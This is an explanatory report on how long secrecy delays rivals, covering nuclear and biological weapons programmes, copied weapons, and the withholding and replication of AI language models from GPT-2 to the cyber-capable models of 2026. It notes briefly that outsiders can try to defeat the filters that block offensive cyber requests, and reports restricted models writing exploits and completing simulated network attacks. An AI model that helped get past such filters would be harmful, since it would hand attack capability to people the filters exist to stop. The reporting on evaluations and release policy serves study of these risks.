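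According to the National Security Archive (2025), the designers could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody's expression would give away an answer. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they submitted their design to a hypothetical test. A senior colleague later told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

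Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the three physicists succeeded. Censors removed most of the report, but what remains of Livermore's own review calls the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Papers released in 2025 weaken his objection somewhat. In them the report's editor, a veteran weapons designer, tells officials that the experiment was a success, although the censors left no evidence to judge this by. The editor also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of new American doctorates.

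The experiment left out nearly everything expensive. The designers assumed that their country already had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. An appendix to the report put the cost of the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred workers. Nobody machined a part or cast an explosive, so the experiment hardly tested the skills that had troubled the British. It showed that by the 1960s secrecy did little to protect the basic idea of a bomb, and perhaps not much to protect a design on paper.

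A simple calculation shows when secrecy about a design delays the bomb itself. Suppose a country needs m years to produce the material and d years to finish a design if it has the secret. It can do both at once, so it needs whichever time is longer, max(m, d). If withholding the secret adds s years to the design work, it delays the bomb by

max(m, d + s) − max(m, d)

Let d be two years and s be one. If the material takes four years, withholding the design does not delay the bomb, because the country would have been waiting for plutonium anyway. If the material takes one year, withholding the design delays the bomb by the full year. In practice, designers also need some material to experiment with, so the two jobs cannot overlap completely. But the calculation explains why stolen drawings saved the Soviet Union so little time, and it implies that secrecy about design becomes more valuable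 as material becomes easier to obtain.

### Why later programmes took longer

Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower, even though nuclear information and equipment have spread since the 1940s. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six failed, and the outcome of Iran's project was undecided when he wrote.

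The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference between early and later projects. Leaving out Iran, ten of the sixteen projects succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the starting date made no difference, the probability that all seven would be among the ten successes is about 1%.

Hymans, a political scientist, attributes most of the slowdown to bad management. Building a bomb requires many scientists and technicians to cooperate and report problems honestly, which they do when managers respect their professional judgement. Many of the later projects were run under rulers who relied on fear and rewards instead. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had taken over the Iraqi programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head thought it would take two years but said one to avoid giving offence, and the son-in-law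 gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

Money cannot explain the pattern, since China built its bomb during a period of famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil wealth. Libya bought everything the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in crates. Export controls explain only part of the pattern, because governments began enforcing them seriously in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Foreign experts did not reliably help either. Juan Perón of Argentina put his nuclear programme under an Austrian physicist who turned out to be a fraud.

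But the quality of management is hard to judge without knowing the result. Beria's police ran the Soviet project, which looks like the kind of coercion that should have ruined it. Hymans replies that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the system. He credits China's success to officials who kept Mao away from the work. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, names the official who protected the Chinese scientists, Nie Rongzhen, but also notes that Mao had pushed hard for the bomb. These explanations may be right, but a theory that allows such exceptions afterwards is less useful for predicting how long the next country will take.

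North Korea is harder for Hymans to explain. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, largely failed, as he would expect of such a government. But by 2017 it had tested a weapon many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Bad management seems to have delayed the program by years without stopping it.

Iraq also fits more than one explanation. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, since Iraq had bought advanced furnaces, presses and cameras but had to develop much of the technique itself. Iraq may also have wasted the skilled people it had. Under either explanation, American secrecy was not the main obstacle.

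### Centrifuges within reach of most countries

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks governments overestimate the technical obstacles. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. He concludes that nearly every country could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or restricted parts.

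Enriching uranium for a bomb takes a much smaller plant and workforce than it did during the Manhattan Project. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge with a later centrifuge plant. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people under a 44-acre roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

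The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a report from more than fifty years earlier in which an American contractor warned that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, but classification did not keep the technology exclusive for long. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had acquired the machines with only minimal technical and human resources. In his view, the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

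Kemp and Hymans disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because Hymans counts attempts to build a bomb and Kemp counts centrifuge programmes. Many of the countries Kemp counts, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, Kemp says that most countries stopped at having the ability, and that a government still has to know how to run a research programme. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that did not know how. Hymans sees such failures as the normal result of a recent weapons project, whereas Kemp sees them as a small minority of cases.

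Iran's record supports Hymans on how long a programme takes. By his account, Iran worked for 25 years before it began accumulating uranium enriched to 20%, which is still below weapons grade. A real organisation may take decades to build a machine that a few dozen competent people could build in principle. Kemp's evidence is more relevant to what a supplier can achieve by withholding parts and drawings. He would keep export controls because they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and hinder badly run programmes. But he does not think they are an obstacle to a competent government that has decided to build a basic centrifuge.

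In the calculation above, cheap centrifuges reduce m, the time needed for the material. This makes the secrecy of weapon designs more important, but the Nth Country Experiment suggests that less of the design is still secret.

### Biological programmes with money

Biological weapons need no scarce metal and no plant the size of Oak Ridge, so skill and organisation should matter even more. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. She argues that the knowledge belongs to groups who have worked together, and that it accumulates only if managers keep them together and let them share it.

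The Soviet programme had money and experts, but its managers often kept the experts apart for secrecy, dividing the work between institutes that knew little about one another. When a new plant in Kazakhstan took over a process from older military sites, it received written procedures but still needed experienced staff from elsewhere and several years of work. Withholding information within the programme slowed its own scientists, much as the German army's secrecy had kept Bothe from learning about the boron.

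Aum Shinrikyo was rich for a private group, with assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, but its attempts to use them are not known to have harmed anyone. The sect gave the work to a few trusted members who lacked the right training, and they could not ask outside specialists for help without exposing themselves. Its chemists had more relevant skills, and their nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

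We cannot tell from two such different organisations how much money or management matters on average. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) covers about two dozen countries that have had biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was a major exception, with tens of thousands of staff over more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have learned to spread biological agents on a large scale.

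Cross and Carus think that most governments saw little military use for biological weapons and therefore never tried very hard to develop them. Many later programmes were meant to produce only poisons for assassinations. A small programme with poor results may therefore reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of skill. Aum is better evidence that a lack of skill can stop a determined group, because the sect wanted mass killing and had the money to pursue it.

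### Copying a warship and copying a fighter

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019) that copying advanced weapons has become harder over the past century. A modern weapon has so many interacting parts that an imitator who steals the plans still has to discover how to make the parts work together. The Gillis illustrate this growing complexity with fighter software, which went from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to about 1.7 million in the F-22 and about 5.6 million in the F-35.

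The Gillis mainly compare two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain put the battleship *Dreadnought* into service in 1906, and Germany had its first equivalent in 1909. The United States put the F-22, a fighter that is hard to detect by radar, into service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, even though China had spied extensively and had much better access to foreign technology than Germany had. By these dates, the delay grew from three years to twelve, and the Gillis considered the J-20 inferior even then, especially in its engines.

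Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh answered the Gillis in the same journal later that year. One objection is that a stealth fighter is close to the most complex thing any military buys, so it is weak evidence about drones or software, where civilian companies spread much of the knowledge. Another is that a rival may not want an exact copy. China designed the J-20 for its own needs and has since, by most estimates, built more of them than the United States built F-22s. For an opponent who has to face the aircraft, an adequate substitute ends the delay even if the original remains better, so the Gillis' standard of equal performance overstates how long the delay lasts.

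### What a digital product changes

Scarce material, hands-on skill and the need for a large organisation all lengthen a delay, even if nothing is kept secret. Every new maker of a physical weapon has to overcome these obstacles, but only the first maker of a digital product does, because anyone who obtains the finished file can copy it at almost no cost and every copy works as well as the original.

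Machines can take over tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call "black boxing". At Los Alamos, rows of women with mechanical calculators did the arithmetic of an explosion, while a later programme could buy a computer. But Iraq found that it still needed people who knew how to use the machines it bought. The weights of an AI model are a more complete black box. Training a large model takes scarce computing power and experienced engineers, and the need for both slowed the copying of GPT-3 after 2020. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of the engineers' skill without having to acquire it.

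Secrecy therefore accounts for a much larger share of the delay for a digital product than it did for the atomic bomb. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium, but a rival that obtains a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of training it. A single leak can thus end the delay that secrecy provided within hours.

The delay also depends on what the user wants from the model. If a model finds a software flaw and writes a program to exploit it, the program is ready to use. If it explains how to make a physical weapon, the user must still obtain the materials and learn the laboratory work, which is where Aum failed. A model that could watch a beginner work and correct mistakes might teach some of the missing skill, but the user would still need the materials.

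## Language models withheld from 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 but said it would not release it. AI researchers usually published their models, so this was the field's first real test of withholding. Students, university groups, start-ups and some of the world's richest companies could all have undone the decision, and they reacted differently.

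### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. Its weights were 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters, and it could continue almost any opening in fairly fluent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to withhold the full model to fear that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including misleading news, impersonations and phishing messages.

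OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, and hoped only to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May, it published a second model, began sharing the two largest with selected partners, and adopted the term "staged release".

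| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the largest public GPT-2 | What other groups had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published nothing comparable |
| May | 355 million | Built a similar model, Grover, and kept its large versions back |
| August | 774 million | Replicated GPT-2 in more than five places, without publishing a full-size copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published several models as large or larger |

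OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, the last stage of its release, 264 days after announcing the model. Before then, four research groups studied the unreleased model. One of them, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the averages as 6.07 for the model published in May, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release. The same figures suggest that most of the capability it could have withheld was already public by August.

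### Leahy and the Brown students

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's, through a programme that lends computing power to researchers, without asking him for a formal application.

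Leahy thought that releasing the model might help people learn to deal with misinformation online. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and three of its researchers spoke with him for an hour, but he still planned to release it. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, persuaded him that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the weights, although he still held most of his views on GPT-2 itself.

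*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that quotes Leahy's essay of the same name, praises Leahy for asking for objections first and so avoiding the unilateralist's curse. One commenter thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris confirmed he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement. A threat to publish was apparently the quickest way to start the conversation, because the field had no established channels.

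Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2. OpenAI helped him test it, and it was much worse than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* reports the results as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy scored 109, meaning the copy was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 109 equally likely words, compared with about nine for GPT-2. Leahy considered his copy less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He thought he knew how to fix it but decided not to try. A commenter on LessWrong called his decision to withhold it purely symbolic. He had also already published his code and a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the largest one OpenAI had released at the time.

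Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice in August and published a full-size copy of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's third release. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had shown it was not. Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They also rebuilt the training data, which people were still downloading close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

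The students succeeded partly because Google again lent the computing power, which would have cost about $50,000 to rent, and because the Grover team had published code that they could adapt. Few spammers would have had either the money or a sponsor. Google owned the scarce equipment and could have stopped both replications by asking what they were for, but its programme seems to have existed mainly to test and advertise its chips.

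OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 kept the model from spreading for only about six months. But OpenAI had described the decision as a way to gain time, and it achieved most of what the company had planned. The Brown students' copy shortened the delay from 264 days to a little over 180.

Most of the smaller groups that could have published a copy did not. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists Hugging Face, which makes tools for language models, and the Grover team among those that followed the company's example. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, disagreed with OpenAI about the danger but still released only a small version of its own model, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. OpenAI found it awkward to coordinate with other groups because this meant talking candidly about secret systems, and it often did not know whom to approach.

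Large companies mostly followed their own plans. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Publishing the code helped its business by encouraging people to train models on Nvidia's chips. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of a model slightly larger than GPT-2, and in October Google published the weights of one with 11 billion parameters. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models were already public, but said it had kept to its schedule to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

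### Grover and the case for release

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The researchers concluded that defenders need the generator itself, and they released the large versions they had initially withheld. The Brown students cited this result as a reason for publishing their own model.

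OpenAI's tests partly supported the argument. Its detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, and training on the output of larger models made detection more reliable. But a filter with 95% accuracy raises mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 49,500 of the others, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI said a working system would probably need at minimum, the share of false alarms falls to about one in eleven. In 2019, then, release gave defenders a tool that could flag suspicious text but not confirm that a machine had written it, and gave anyone trying to evade detection something to practise on.

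### Whether anyone misused GPT-2

OpenAI kept its full model exclusive for about six months, so the withholding did buy time, whether or not anyone would have abused the model. The value of that time depends on what people would have done with earlier access. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", which seemed to support critics who had already called the withholding a publicity stunt.

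The evidence that GPT-2 was harmless is also limited. OpenAI said that it could not know of every threat, and for most of the period only the smaller versions were public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, had shown that someone could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others. Nobody seems to have done this in practice, perhaps because human writers were cheap and the model's text often went off topic.

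*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the model's release at OpenAI, comparing forecasts of a technology's risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of saying when. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify a policy in the present.

### The companies that caught up with GPT-3

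OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI released none of the weights, even for small versions, and let approved users work with the model on its servers.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how other organisations obtained models similar to GPT-3. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3 itself. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if training it to predict text took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. He spent some 500 hours on the study and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Most of his figures are estimates, so he gives 90% intervals, ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

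DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model than GPT-3 in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. It did not publish a paper about the model, Gopher, for another year. Outsiders could first obtain a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months, in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, to researchers who applied for it. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get access.

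Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. He later accepted that it was very probably a good deal weaker overall, so the 23-month gap between them understates the time needed to match GPT-3. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that nobody had released a clearly better model for anyone to download.

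OpenAI's refusal to release the weights therefore hardly mattered to DeepMind, which could build a better model itself, but it kept a comparable model from the general public for well over two years. This result follows from Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about a laboratory that publishes a paper but withholds the weights.

The cost of catching up fell quickly. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with the 90% intervals in brackets.

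| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| People in the core team | 25 | 11 |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. Nvidia's newer processor could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used, and Meta seems to have kept its processors busier. More published research and free software also made the work easier.

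Cottier concludes that computing power was the main obstacle and skill the second. For an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times), and collecting the text cost less than either. Money could partly replace skill. With about $2 million for computing, a project could not have afforded many mistakes, so only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have copied GPT-3. Four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with large models could have done it with about $10 million.

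He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. He found none made by academics, independent groups or government laboratories working alone. This supports the view that withholding a model stops those who cannot afford to replicate it and only delays those who can. But a secret government project would not have appeared in his data, and the sample covers one kind of model over two years.

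Running a finished model was far cheaper. In July 2022, an international group of researchers published BLOOM, a model the size of GPT-3. Cottier estimated that someone could use it to generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240, after one strong computer science graduate had spent about three months setting it up.

### What the publicity gave away

According to Cottier, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped the spread of similar models more than any other factor, followed by donated computing power and then free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines, but they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they were made larger.

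OpenAI had published this second finding in January 2020. Its researchers measured a model's loss, L, which is high when the model predicts text badly, and found that it falls with the amount of computing power, C, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under the formula, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. A company could estimate how much a very expensive training run would lower the loss before paying for it. The formula is short enough to remember after one reading, whereas GPT-3's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes.

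The paper on GPT-3 attracted little attention outside the field at first. OpenAI published it on 28 May without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and Google searches for the model stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak until 11 July. They peaked a week or two later, after people with access to the model had begun posting examples of it writing working software. OpenAI had limited access to keep the model under control, but the users it admitted did the most to publicize it. A developer that withholds the weights but shows the results still gives its strongest rivals the main thing they lack, which is proof that the technology works, as Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union.

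It is hard to say how much of its lead OpenAI lost this way. Cottier estimates that without the two papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to either discover the formula or build a model as capable as GPT-3, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the growth of training runs before 2020, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early, and lowered the figure after talking to people in the field. A senior DeepMind researcher told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" there, while a former Google engineer found it impressive but not surprising. If Cottier's informed guess is right, complete silence would have gained OpenAI about half a year against its strongest rivals, but the company could not then have sold access to the model.

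Cottier thinks both companies gained some time by delaying publication. By his estimate, OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, and both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

Smaller disclosures mattered more to weaker groups. Published training code, datasets and technical settings each removed part of the work, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". He estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer group, by two months (one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks).

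### EleutherAI's smaller model

Leahy helped found EleutherAI in July 2020, about a year after deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account, gives its first goal as a public replication of GPT-3. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted outsiders to be able to study such models and did not want the dangers to stay hidden inside companies.

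EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but never released a model as large. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that the computers Google lent through its programme, which had been enough for GPT-2, would have taken more than two years to train the larger model. The cloud computing company CoreWeave then offered its machines in exchange for an open model that its customers could use. In February 2022 EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and took about a sixth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

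Leahy later wrote that EleutherAI never meant to publish everything. He said that while he led the group, it would not release a model that advanced what AI could do, and it delayed or withheld some discoveries because they might be dangerous. On this account, the volunteers stopped where they did partly because they did not want to speed up the field.

A shortage of processors explains the smaller model at least as well as Leahy's rule does. One of the model's main developers thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. The rule would also have allowed a full copy of GPT-3 in 2022, because several companies had better models by then. It may have mattered more for the discoveries that the group kept to itself, but outsiders cannot judge how important those were.

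### Changes since 2022

The public got a model comparable to GPT-3 through a leak, a route Cottier had not seen in any of his cases. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. One of the models beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Within about a week, somebody had put the weights online for anyone to download. The leak came 33 months after the GPT-3 paper.

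Developers have also become more secretive about their methods, as Cottier expected with 70% confidence. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, did not give the model's size or explain how the company had trained it. But every developer now knows the main insight of 2020, that larger training runs produce better models. Many more companies can also afford them, and the best open-weight models are now months rather than years behind the closed ones.

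Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes free software that can retrain the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI never withheld that version, so the $20 figure does not apply to the larger model it withheld in 2019, but that model has also become far cheaper to train.

Competition has given companies another motive for releasing a model. On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do it before a rival did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. The email, reproduced in Willison (2026), became public in a lawsuit. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025.

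## Restricted AI models and their open-weight rivals, 2025–2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began withholding models again, mainly because the models had become good at breaking into computers. Open-weight rivals were only months behind these models, whereas after GPT-3 most people waited more than two years for a comparable model they could download.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April 2026 and withheld it from everyone else, including most security professionals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

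OpenAI caught up within weeks, at least on tests of this kind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates both models to April. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of AISI's simulated networks, so Anthropic may have kept a small lead. By late July, four publicly available closed models had also completed The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

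The public versions of these models often have the ability to do offensive work, but the companies use filters to block most of it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is for approved defenders, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as help in getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the same generation, answered 1.5%. An outsider who wants the restricted capability can therefore try to defeat a filter instead of building a model.

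OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within limits set by researchers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every customer it had approved for simulated attacks. In OpenAI's tests, the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote exploits for 166 with the same research tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on the company's own danger scale, one level above the model's predecessor.

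It is less clear how soon a rival matched GPT-6 Cyber, because these figures compare it only with OpenAI's earlier models. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, allow a rough comparison with Anthropic. Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run it completed, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed in all 12 of its attempts. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic has since given vetted organisations a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in November could have been anything from zero to several months.

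### How the open-weight lag is measured

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. To measure it, a tester takes the open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored as high, and counts the time between their release dates. This method can measure the lag only for abilities that open models already have. For example, no open model is known to have solved Zero Energy, so the lag for that ability is still growing.

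In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

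These results have several limits. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so each one moves a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or just the ability to carry out a long plan.

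Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a longer lag in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models using an index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The lag in general ability is often shorter. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks than overall. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall.

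| Who measured | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
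| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The lag probably isn't shrinking steadily. AISI's narrower gap in July is based on two models. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag in general ability, which was about three months in October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly on that measure.

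Whether GLM-5.3 lags behind the strongest American models depends on the test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest American models of the time. But CyberMaterial reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model of the previous generation, had already scored 85.6%, so CyberGym may no longer distinguish between the best models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored below both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

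### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within five months, results from Moonshot's next two models supported different conclusions about whether they would.

The joint British and American study tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days after Moonshot launched it and before the weights were public. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% earlier for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models was greatest at the last stage, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The American models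 reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

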